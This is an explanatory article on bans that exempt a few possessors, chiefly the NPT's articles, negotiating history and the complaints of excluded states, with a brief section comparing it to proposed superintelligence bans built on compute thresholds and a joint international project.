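# Bans that exempt a few possessors: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and proposals for a joint superintelligence project

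## What is a ban with sanctioned possessors?

Some international bans forbid a dangerous technology to nearly every state but let a few keep it. The main example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Five states (the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China) kept their nuclear weapons, and every other party agreed never to acquire any. Several recent proposals would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, in a similar way. They would allow only one international project, or a few states acting together, to build it.

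A ban with sanctioned possessors, or discriminatory prohibition regime, is an international ban that forbids most states from having or doing something that it permits for named or licensed holders. These holders, which may be states or other bodies, are the sanctioned possessors. "Sanctioned" here means authorised, not punished. "Discriminatory" means that the rules give different parties different duties, whether or not the difference is unjust.

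### Equal bans

An equal ban binds all its parties by the same rule. The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest example. It opened for signature in April 1972, entered into force in March 1975 and has 189 parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Each party agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and to destroy any it has or divert them to peaceful purposes. The treaty gives no separate status to states that had such weapons in 1972. A majority of the parties must accept an amendment for it to take effect, and no party has a veto.

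Some states already had arsenals when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under international inspection. The convention took effect in 1997, and its implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons or OPCW (2023), counts 193 member states. The OPCW calls a state with a stockpile to destroy a "possessor state", but the label carries no permission to keep anything. The last possessor state, the United States, destroyed its final declared munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, as OPCW (2023) confirmed the same day. A ban is discriminatory in the sense used here when it sets different rules for different parties. The convention obliged every party to have no chemical weapons, so it was not discriminatory, even though some parties still had them during its first twenty-six years.

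The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons equally for all its members. It entered into force in 2021 and had 74 ratifications by April 2026, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a reference work for diplomats. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has joined the treaty.

### Exemptions by purpose, by status and by institution

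Equal bans have exemptions too, so the type of ban depends on who can qualify for an exemption, not on whether one exists.

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals with the most direct use as weapons, such as nerve agents. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a party to make or hold them for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, in quantities it can justify and never more than one tonne in total. Most production must take place at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may be larger than 100 litres. A second facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medical work need not declare anything.

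The single small facility is closely supervised. The state must describe a new facility at least 180 days before it opens, report each year what it made, used and stored, forecast the next year's output, and admit inspectors and their monitoring instruments. The state may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another party to the treaty, and the recipient may not pass them on.

This is an exemption by purpose. It depends on what the holder does with the thing, and any party that meets the conditions can claim the exemption. For example, the United States and Malta have the same one-tonne ceiling.

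An exemption by status, like the NPT's, depends on who the holder is. Such a treaty either names the exempt states or sets a date by which a state must already have had the technology. Other states cannot qualify through good conduct, need, or willingness to accept more inspectors than anyone else.

Under an exemption by institution, one international body may do what no state may do alone. Every member state is under the same prohibition, and any access it has comes through its seat in the body. The United States proposed an authority of roughly this kind for atomic energy in 1946, but it was never created. Such a scheme can still be very unequal, depending on who owns the body, who votes in it and who gets what it produces. If membership is limited to a closed list of states, the scheme is in practice an exemption by status.

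### The text of the NPT

The treaty's full text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has a preamble and eleven articles, most a paragraph or two long.

Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, so the class had closed eighteen months before anyone could sign. Hamidi (2019), in *Law as discursive resource*, a study of how negotiators arrived at the two categories, remarks that the definition freezes material reality at one moment in history. Under the treaty's wording, a state's legal status does not depend on whether it has nuclear weapons now. India, which exploded its first device in 1974, cannot enter the class however many warheads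 it builds. The five nuclear-weapon states cannot leave it either. If the United Kingdom dismantled its whole arsenal, it would still have exploded a bomb before 1967.

Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so the wording allows one of the five to help another with a design. Article I also does not limit how many weapons the five may build. Under Article II, all the other parties agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a device is not exempt because a state says it is for a peaceful purpose such as excavation.

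No sentence in the treaty confers a right to possess nuclear weapons. The NPT does not prohibit the five nuclear-weapon states from keeping theirs, because Article II does not apply to them. Hamidi holds that this legal distinction still legitimates possession for some states and not others.

**Article III** requires each non-nuclear-weapon state, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states, to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The safeguards cover all source material (such as natural uranium) and all special fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities. The state must begin negotiating its agreement with the IAEA by the time it joins the treaty, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months of the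 start of talks. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists only three parties that still lack an agreement: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia.

The treaty does bind the nuclear-weapon states as exporters, because no party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. The treaty's use of the word "peaceful" leaves a gap, since fuelling a military submarine is neither a weapons use nor obviously a peaceful one. This is partly why Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help has caused heated argument at the IAEA.

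**Article IV** affirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II. All parties also undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so are to help develop nuclear energy elsewhere, with regard for the needs of poorer regions. The article does not list permitted activities, and it does not mention enrichment, the process that raises the share of the fissile isotope in uranium and can yield either reactor fuel or bomb material. Iran claims a right to enrich under Article IV, but the United States, as Hamidi notes, has repeatedly denied that Iran has this right.

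**Article V** is now mainly of historical interest, but it is the treaty's most literal example of benefit sharing, the practice of giving excluded states access, money or technology in return for their restraint. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for work such as digging canals. Non-nuclear-weapon states could not have the devices, so the parties undertook to share the benefits with them through an international body or bilateral agreements. The charge was to be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs.

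**Article VI** commits each party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces. This applies to all parties, not only the five nuclear-weapon states. The United Nations describes the NPT as the only binding commitment to disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states in any multilateral treaty. But it is weaker than the chemical weapons commitment, because Article VI contains no deadline for disarmament, no figure for warheads and no provision for inspectors. The preamble is more explicit and mentions the liquidation of all existing stockpiles, but only as something the parties desire.

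None of the treaty's eleven articles contains a security assurance, which is a promise by a nuclear-armed state not to use nuclear weapons against a state that has none, or to help such a state if it is attacked with them. The preamble only recalls the UN Charter's general rule against the threat or use of force. The assurances that exist are in Security Council resolutions and in unilateral statements by the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

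**Article VII** preserves the right of any group of states to set up a regional zone free of nuclear weapons.

Article VIII makes the treaty very hard to change. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can force a conference to consider it. Approval takes a majority of all parties (96 of 191), including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors on the day the proposal circulates. Each of the five therefore has a permanent veto, while other board members can veto only amendments circulated during their terms. The amendment must then be ratified by a majority that includes all of these same states. Even then, it binds only the parties that have ratified it, so it cannot impose a new duty on a nuclear-weapon state without that state's consent.

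The same article provides for a conference five years after the treaty's entry into force to review how it is working, and for others at five-year intervals if a majority of parties request them. At these Review Conferences, the parties judge how each side has carried out its part.

**Article X** covers exit and duration. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the UN Security Council, and state what the events are. The party itself judges whether they suffice. The Biological Weapons Convention, which exempts no party from its ban, has a withdrawal clause in nearly the same words.

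Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to use the withdrawal clause in mid-November 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on the country earlier in the year, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities in Tehran.

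Article X of the NPT called for a conference after twenty-five years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely.

### Who is in and who is out

The NPT has 191 parties, or 190 without North Korea. The most recent to join was Palestine, in 2015. Four states have never joined: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. As the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* points out, the cut-off date means they could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states. South Sudan could do so now, but the other three would first have to give up their nuclear weapons.

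North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, threatened to leave in 1993 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003. The Secretary-General of the United Nations urged it to reconsider, and his spokesperson noted that no party had withdrawn in the treaty's 33 years. Part of the legal dispute is about the notice period. North Korea had suspended its 1993 notice one day before it would have taken effect, and in 2003 it argued that only that one day remained. Other governments replied that it had to give a new three months' notice and a proper statement of reasons.

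The parties have never settled whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) classes it as one because the UN disarmament office still lists its accession. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests since announcing its withdrawal, as Euronews (2026) reported during the Review Conference of spring 2026. In a statement during the conference, its UN ambassador, Kim Song, called the withdrawal "a legitimate process", in Asia Business Daily's translation, and said the treaty does not bind his country under any circumstances.

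### The same design applied to AI

A ban on superintelligence would need something that inspectors can measure, and most proposals use computing power. Developers train an AI model by running arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, on specialised chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a fragment of text in the training data). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. A compute threshold is a limit on that total, above which a treaty would forbid training or require permission for it. Like the one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals, it uses a measurable quantity as a proxy for a danger that inspectors cannot measure directly. Many of these proposals exempt a consortium, a project owned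 and governed by several states, which would be the only lawful developer of the most advanced AI. That is an exemption by institution, or by status if only certain states may belong. Excluded states would typically share in the benefits, for example through access to the consortium's models. No such treaty exists, and the proposals differ on who should own the consortium and whether even the consortium should be free to build superintelligence.

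## Why did states without nuclear weapons sign the NPT?

In *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the negotiations, Hunt counts fifty-five countries that signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature. All but three of them accepted a prohibition that exempted five states. Most had no prospect of building a bomb, but a few did. In May 1968, Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, had asked a class of American officers how long it would take "Germany, Japan, Italy, India, and others" to build one. Germany, Japan and Italy eventually joined the treaty, but India still has not.

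### From the Irish resolutions to a joint draft

In October 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN General Assembly to set up a committee on the dangers of the further spread of nuclear weapons. His immediate worry was American practice in Europe rather than governments building bombs in secret. Sokolski's *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us about Its Future?* describes the "dual key" system, in which the United States kept custody of nuclear warheads, its NATO allies owned the guns and aircraft that would deliver them, and both governments had to agree before anyone fired. American control was looser in practice. Congressional investigators found German aircraft fuelled, loaded with American nuclear weapons and ready to take off.

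Aiken wanted the nuclear states to keep control of their weapons. He wanted the other states not to make or acquire any, and to open their reactors to inspection. He thought everyone would gain from this, because each new nuclear state would make accidents more likely, as well as catalytic war, in which a small state's use of the bomb draws the superpowers into a nuclear exchange. In 1962 he told the Assembly that the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons in a country that had none might be like "pushing a gun through a neighbor's window".

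Aiken offered the non-nuclear states no compensation because he thought they needed none, as they would be safer and would save the cost of an arsenal. Sokolski's later lecture notes, *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), report that he also rejected the idea of making superpower disarmament a condition of the agreement. He told states that disliked one-sided inspections that they should welcome them as a trial run for inspecting the superpowers.

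Western governments were wary. When the first draft came to a vote in 1958, thirty-seven states supported it, but forty-four abstained, including the United States, Britain, Italy and Japan, and Aiken withdrew it. The next year Washington supported a revised text, while Moscow complained that it still let the United States send weapons to Europe as long as Americans controlled them. In 1960 the two switched positions. The wording had become stricter, and the United States was by then promoting the Multilateral Force, a jointly run NATO fleet of missile submarines. The Assembly adopted an Irish text, resolution 1665, in 1961.

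That same year Sweden proposed asking non-nuclear states on what conditions they would promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Sokolski, who prefers Aiken's version of the bargain to the one that replaced it, thinks this changed the premise of the talks, because by asking for conditions the UN more or less conceded that renunciation was a favour. Sixty-two governments replied in 1962. Most said they would renounce nuclear weapons if particular neighbours, or every state in their region, did the same, a condition the superpowers could not simply grant. Italy wanted the nuclear powers to halt their build-up.

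China tested its first nuclear device in October 1964. The following June, India and Sweden proposed combining a non-proliferation agreement with measures to begin capping the superpowers' arms race. The UN General Assembly responded with resolution 2028 on 19 November 1965. *NPT@50*, an issue brief from the Indian defence institute IDSA, lists the resolution's five principles: a treaty should have no loopholes, embody an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations, be a step towards disarmament, contain workable provisions to make it effective, and leave states free to create regional nuclear-free zones. Critics judged every later draft by the principle of balance.

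Negotiators could make little progress until the United States and the Soviet Union had settled their dispute over nuclear weapons in NATO. The United States began negotiating seriously only when West Germany and other allies showed little enthusiasm for the Multilateral Force. The Soviet Union accepted wording that let American weapons stay in Europe under American control. On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that included members of both alliances and eight states that belonged to neither, although France never took its seat.

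### Which demands became clauses

The draft of August 1967 had a preamble and eight articles, according to *Disarmament and Related Matters*, a chapter of the United Nations yearbook for that year. Article III, on inspections, was blank because the sponsors could not agree on a formula. Three matters that non-nuclear states cared about appeared only in the preamble: the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, the intention to end the arms race, and the right to form regional zones. Articles V, VI and VII, which were added later, cover these matters. Mexico had asked the sponsors to move their declarations on peaceful uses and disarmament out of the preamble, where they were not binding.

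| Demand | Who pressed it | What the treaty contains | What the drafters refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear technology | Brazil, India, Mexico, Nigeria | Article IV: a right to peaceful nuclear energy and the "fullest possible exchange" | A duty to give nuclear aid, which Spain and Mexico sought |
| Peaceful explosions | Brazil, India, Nigeria | Article V: explosions as a low-cost service | National ownership of the devices |
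| Inspections that spare industry | West Germany, Japan | Article III and preamble: limited checks, with a role for Europe's own inspectors | Gradual inspection of the nuclear powers' civil plants, a Swedish proposal |
| Disarmament | India, Romania, Mexico, Brazil | Article VI: negotiations in good faith | A production freeze, a programme or a deadline |
| Later leverage over the nuclear powers | United Kingdom, Italy, Nigeria | Article VIII: reviews; Article X: a 25-year term | An exit right if disarmament stalled |
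| Security assurances | Brazil, India, Nigeria, Romania, United Arab Republic (Egypt) | Nothing | A promise of non-use or of help |

Sokolski thinks Brazil and India's interest in digging canals with nuclear explosives may have been genuine rather than cover, even though both countries were keeping a weapons option open. The United States had advertised such explosions since the early 1960s, and Nigeria, Mexico and Ethiopia, which had no nuclear programmes, argued just as hard that no treaty should leave them in "perpetual inferiority" in any field of knowledge.

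West Germany and Japan feared that the superpowers would use inspections to steal industrial secrets. In 1967, West Germany's foreign minister called the unhindered civilian use of nuclear energy a vital interest and mentioned his country's work on fast breeders, reactors that produce more fuel than they consume. He wanted inspectors to check only the end products, if possible with automatic instruments. The final text gave him part of what he wanted. It refers to monitoring material at "certain strategic points" and lets states meet their obligations through EURATOM, the Western European nuclear agency, whose inspectors West German firms already knew.

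The 25-year limit came from an Italian proposal for a treaty of fixed length that would renew automatically for each party unless that party gave notice six months before the term ended. This would have let states threaten to leave if the nuclear powers had done nothing. The drafters kept the fixed length but replaced each party's choice about renewal with a conference that would decide on extension for all parties. In 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely. The drafters also rejected a Nigerian request to let parties withdraw on the express ground that the treaty's disarmament aims were "being frustrated".

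Britain suggested that the review conference examine whether the purposes in the preamble, as well as the articles, were being fulfilled. This mattered because it gave the other parties a regular occasion to ask about the preamble's language on disarmament, which was stronger than that of the articles.

The nuclear powers conceded least on disarmament itself. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967) includes a statement by the Indian delegate, V. C. Trivedi, that the ideal treaty would contain a specific programme of disarmament. He recognised that the nuclear powers would not consider one, so he proposed a separate article affirming their solemn resolve to undertake meaningful measures, with a link to the review conference. Article VI is close to what he proposed, but India still refused to sign the treaty.

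### Resolution 255

Brazil, Romania and the United Arab Republic wanted security guarantees, but the nuclear powers kept these out of the treaty. Brazil's representative argued that no government could explain to its public why it had given up a deterrent without "reasonable and lasting assurances" against nuclear attack or blackmail. Romania wanted the nuclear powers to promise never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that had renounced them.

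They offered a Security Council resolution instead. The Council adopted resolution 255 on 19 June 1968 by 10 votes to none, with 5 abstentions (reprinted in an American legal journal as *U.N. Resolution on Security Assurances for Parties to the Treaty*, 1969). According to Hunt, the Council's nuclear-armed permanent members were to act immediately under the resolution if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom also made identical declarations.

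This promise of help covered only states that joined the treaty, and it did not include a pledge not to use nuclear weapons against them. It also depended on the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. The government in Taiwan held China's seat in 1968, but once the People's Republic took it over in 1971, China could have vetoed any Council action against a Chinese nuclear threat to India.

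Trivedi had already seen the weakness in September 1967, when he told the committee that assurances are not the same as security. He argued that the threat came from the arsenals, so the first step was to stop them growing, and guarantees against the existing weapons came second. In July 1968 H. R. Vohra, Washington correspondent of the *Times of India*, more bluntly described a world split into the nuclear club, the allies it protected, and countries with no usable guarantee from anyone.

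### India's refusal

The most famous phrase of the negotiations came from India. Hunt, citing the Geneva committee's record for 23 May 1967, reports that Trivedi said his government could "tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" in its economic and peaceful development. IDSA attributes the remark about atomic apartheid to another Indian diplomat, M. A. Husain, at the same meeting. Hunt is probably right, because the committee's attendance lists for June and September 1967 list Trivedi as head of the Indian delegation and do not mention Husain.

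Trivedi was protesting about reactors and peaceful explosives, though people often quote the phrase as a protest against the five arsenals. Hunt takes this as evidence that postcolonial governments feared for their development and standing more than for their military position. But four months later, in September, Trivedi was much less tolerant of the military inequality. He said Article II imposed a "discriminatory prohibition" on states without nuclear weapons while giving the nuclear powers a licence to continue. He wanted every state to stop manufacturing nuclear weapons. He also wanted the same inspections for all, which he thought the drafters could achieve by striking the words "non-nuclear-weapon States" from Article III.

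China was the harder problem for India. India's minister of external affairs complained in 1967 that his country had shown restraint and would end up "in a much worse position than China", which had shown none and would keep its weapons whether or not it signed. That April the prime minister's secretary, L. K. Jha, visited Moscow, Washington and London to seek a nuclear guarantee, but he did not get one that his government found credible.

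IDSA's brief draws on three Indian government papers from April 1968, which suggest that India's public speeches did not fully reflect its private reasoning. In one, Husain advised the delegation to propose no amendments, since an amendment might imply a commitment to sign. He also advised against dwelling on China, because the superpowers might respond with better assurances and the public might demand a bomb. He privately thought some of India's arguments were poor, including the distinction between peaceful and military explosives, which he called "scientifically untenable". A committee of senior officials then told the delegation to vote for any stronger disarmament language and to say that it did not go far enough.

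IDSA concludes that the idealism was largely a cover for national interest, including the wish to keep a weapons option. The papers partly support this, but they show how officials presented a decision the government had already taken, so they are weaker evidence of its causes. The opposition member M. R. Masani criticised the policy on 3 April, according to the record of the Parliament of India (1968). He quoted a summary of it: no treaty, no bomb, no bilateral guarantees and no reliance on the Security Council. He said this told everyone what India would not do, and asked what it would do.

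### Four states that joined

Sweden signed in August 1968 and ratified in January 1970, two months before the treaty took effect. It was neutral, and Sokolski notes that it was still developing an option to build nuclear weapons during the talks. Its delegates had said that a small and defenceless country could give up nuclear weapons only if the superpowers disarmed.

Italy signed in January 1969 and West Germany that November, but neither ratified until May 1975. By then EURATOM had concluded its 1973 inspection agreement with the IAEA. Japan signed in February 1970 and ratified in June 1976. All three were under a nuclear umbrella, meaning a nuclear-armed ally had promised to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Hunt reports that in the summer of 1968 the Johnson administration reaffirmed its commitment to respond with full American military force to nuclear threats against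 NATO members or Japan, and told them that this protection and their own restraint were linked.

### A participation condition

It helps to write the choice as an inequality. A state signs if

R + T − D ≥ pV − K

The left side is the value of joining. R is the restraint by rivals that the state's signature secures, T is what the treaty or allies supply (technology, protection, trade), and D is the harm from lower status. The right side is the value of trying to build the bomb. Here p is the chance that the state's own programme succeeds, V is the weapon's value to the state, and K is the programme's cost plus the harm from any punishment by other states.

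Two invented cases show how it works. The numbers are illustrative and measure nothing.

| | R | T | D | p | V | K | Joining | Building | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally under an umbrella | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 | Signs |
| Unprotected rival of a nuclear state | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 7.6 | Refuses |

The ally's decision is closer than it looks. If its protector leaves and T falls to zero, joining is worth 3 and staying out is worth 4, so the ally refuses. The rival is far from signing. To change its mind, other states would have to raise T from 1 to 8.6 using benefits alone, or K from 2 to 9.6 using punishment alone. Even if joining involved no loss of status, it would be worth 2 to the rival, while staying out would be worth 7.6.

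The formula leaves out a third choice, which is to stay outside the treaty and build no weapons, as India did for several years. That choice is worth at least zero, so even a state too weak to build weapons will sign only if the left side is positive. R counts only the restraint that depends on the state's own signature. If its neighbours would sign regardless, the state benefits from their restraint without signing and has less reason to join.

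### Which explanation fits?

Aiken argues that states signed because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons, and that restraint was its own reward. In the formula, this means R is large. The replies of 1962 are good evidence for him, since most governments asked first about their neighbours. So is the vote of 12 June 1968, when the UN General Assembly commended the treaty in its resolution *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Developing countries made up about two-thirds of the membership, and Hunt argues that many of them wanted somebody to restrain their stronger neighbours, citing the countries around India. Of his examples, Afghanistan voted yes, but Burma abstained.

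Many states asked for concessions, but this does not prove Aiken wrong, because a government willing to sign for nothing would still have reason to ask for something first. Tunisia's delegate said that his country was too poor ever to try for a bomb but was still unhappy about renouncing the right. The fear explanation fits India less well. China, the neighbour India feared most, was exempt, so the treaty offered India little more than Pakistan's restraint.

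Diplomats usually say that the non-nuclear states promised to give up the bomb in return for promises of technology and disarmament. The treaty's two sponsors did not agree on whether they had made such an exchange. The American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, presented the treaty to the UN largely in these terms on 26 April 1968. Later that afternoon, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told the same meeting that its main purpose was to close every channel to the possession of nuclear weapons.

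India did not describe a halt to weapons production as compensation for signing the treaty. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967), its delegate, Trivedi, complains that others had misunderstood the non-aligned position. "Nobody wants any compensation," he said. He argued that a ban on new nuclear states would not last while the existing ones went on making weapons, so production had to stop everywhere. He called this halt non-armament, to distinguish it from disarmament, which means destroying weapons that already exist. Trivedi had an interest in denying that India wanted compensation, since asking for it would have made India's objections look like bargaining. But his argument doesn't depend on his motives, and it makes Article VI look worse, because on his view the drafters had left out a measure the ban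 needed in order to last.

The exchange explains the treaty's wording much better than it explains who signed. Sweden had named superpower disarmament as its condition but ratified without it. India refused to sign even though it got something close to its fallback on disarmament. A concession on the terms of inspection probably did matter, because Italy and West Germany delayed ratification until EURATOM's arrangement was in place.

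Nuclear umbrellas explain more of the cases in which a state could have built a bomb. Hunt lists West Germany, Italy, Israel, South Africa, Australia, Japan and Brazil as the most capable candidates apart from India, and all of them were allies or close partners of the United States. For a protected state, T is high and V is lower, because the guarantee already provides some of what a bomb would. The historian Hal Brands, in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), wonders how much of the restraint came from the guarantee and how much from the American troops stationed in places like West Germany. Israel and Brazil fit the theory badly, since Israel never joined and Brazil abstained in June 1968. Friendly relations with the United States were not enough without a firm commitment to defend the state. Yet Sweden joined without any formal commitment, and one plausible reason is that the treaty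 also bound West Germany and other nearby states that might otherwise have built nuclear weapons.

The last explanation is superpower pressure. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) argue that the United States and the Soviet Union acted partly like a cartel, coercing some states into compliance. Each had learned from early proliferation how badly a new nuclear state could disrupt an alliance. By acting together, they shared the burden of enforcement, and neither could exploit the other's restraint. But coercing every state would have been too burdensome, so the scheme could work only if most states complied voluntarily under a grand bargain. Coe and Vaynman test this argument against the negotiating history and a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime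 substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted.

French diplomats reported from Geneva in February 1968 that the extent of "Soviet-American collusion" bewildered delegates. In May, Kuznetsov asked Goldberg to use American bargaining power on governments in Latin America, Africa and Western Europe. An interview on India and the NPT from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, calls American officials' work to persuade or coerce states into the treaty a "Herculean effort".

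Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' collusion to France's behaviour in NATO and the split between Moscow and Beijing. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in Maddux's collection, doubts this explanation. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany and to the approach of strategic parity, which left each superpower vulnerable to the other and made both want a stable Europe. He adds that both governments put larger Cold War aims ahead of non-proliferation when the two clashed. His argument concerns the causes and consistency of the collusion and does not refute the claim that it happened.

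Pressure also explains some of the restraint that Aiken attributed to fear. Brands, summarising Coe and Vaynman, notes that states are more willing to hold back when they expect the great powers to stop everyone else. Punishing a rival raises its K, which makes its restraint more believable to its neighbours. West Germany's neighbours could expect both superpowers to make it keep its promise, but India had no such assurance about China, which already had the bomb and rejected the treaty.

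The pressure on India was real but mild, and it affected how India refused but apparently nothing else. Husain wrote in his note that the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and Britain were all urging the government to reconsider. He advised against offending them, and the final instructions told the delegation to abstain, to keep its tone polite and not to lead any move for delay.

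## What do excluded states object to, and does it make them defect?

Most governments that disliked the NPT joined it anyway, and they have complained about it as members for more than fifty years. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald sorts their complaints into four kinds and argues, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), that these complaints are gradually weakening the treaty. Christopher Ford, an American lawyer who has run non-proliferation policy at the State Department, thinks the charge of unfairness deserves very little weight.

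### Four complaints

One complaint is that states with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally have to rely for their security on law, norms and other governments' morality. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA until 2009, said that a state with nuclear weapons is "buying insurance against attack", and that states without them had noticed this.

Excluded states also object that the treaty is enforced only against them. The IAEA monitors whether non-nuclear states are building weapons. The UN Security Council can punish those that do, and its five permanent members are the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states. No institution monitors disarmament, and the nuclear powers have rejected repeated proposals to create one.

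Inspections are one-sided too. Article III exempts the five nuclear-weapon states, which volunteer a few facilities for inspection, and inspectors visit only a tiny fraction of the facilities these states own. The IAEA even spends money inspecting Canada and Germany, which pose little risk, to treat all non-nuclear members alike. An essay in *Fighting Proliferation*, a collection on the Federation of American Scientists' website, relies on Aiken's reasoning that the safety every state gains is worth even discriminatory inspections. This reasonably explains what inspections are for, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who bears the burden.

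The last complaint is that the right to peaceful nuclear technology is shrinking. Uranium enrichment and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, can both produce bomb material, so arms controllers want fewer states to do either. The United Arab Emirates permanently gave up both in a 2009 agreement with the United States, which supporters now call the "gold standard" for nuclear trade. Tannenwald says that, to non-nuclear states, the haves seem to be pulling up the drawbridge behind them. When she wrote, six non-nuclear-weapon states were enriching uranium (Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil, Argentina, Japan and Iran), and only Japan also reprocessed.

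Governments have offered substitutes, such as an international fuel bank that would supply states whose usual sellers cut them off. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA called the bank "nuclear apartheid" when the agency approved it in December 2010. But the Indian strategic analyst C. Raja Mohan says in *Living with an Imperfect NPT* that a country can run a successful nuclear power programme without enriching its own fuel if its supply is guaranteed. He also points out that nearly every measure that would make cheating harder adds to the duties of the non-nuclear states, so strengthening the treaty makes it more unequal.

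### What could make the inequality acceptable?

Tannenwald thinks unequal rules can be just, and that states will tolerate them as long as the inequality has a principled basis. For the NPT, that basis is the promise of disarmament, which makes the privilege of the five nuclear states temporary. William Walker, a scholar quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes their possession of nuclear weapons as "a temporary trust". Tannenwald calls such an arrangement a transformation regime, because it is supposed to end in a world without the weapons. She says that end may be far off but has to exist. Many non-nuclear states now believe they belong to a status quo regime, which manages the existing arsenals for the benefit of their owners, and some turned to the 2017 nuclear ban treaty.

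They have grounds for the suspicion. In November 2010 Britain and France signed a fifty-year pact to cooperate on maintaining their nuclear stockpiles. The Obama administration ratified modest cuts with Russia but also committed to a costly modernisation of the American arsenal. Prasad's *The NPT in the Third Nuclear Age*, a brief from an Indian defence institute, reports that by March 2026 all five of the treaty's nuclear-weapon states were modernising or expanding some part of their forces.

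Mohan denies that anyone made the bargain. He says India and other developing countries popularised the idea that disarmament, peaceful uses and non-proliferation are three equal pillars, and that the negotiating record does not support it. He is right that the sponsors never agreed on an exchange, but governments that relied on the American account of the treaty when they joined can feel cheated even if Moscow's account was different.

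Joseph Nye, who ran non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, proposed a different basis. He had defended the two classes of state in a 1985 article, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". In a 2005 column for the Taipei Times he asked what would lead an impartial person who cares about consequences to accept unequal possession, and gave four conditions:

- The holders keep the weapons only for self-defence.
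- They take special steps to make use less likely.
- The weapons help to preserve the independence of all states and do not serve imperial expansion.
- The holders reduce their arsenals as political conditions permit.

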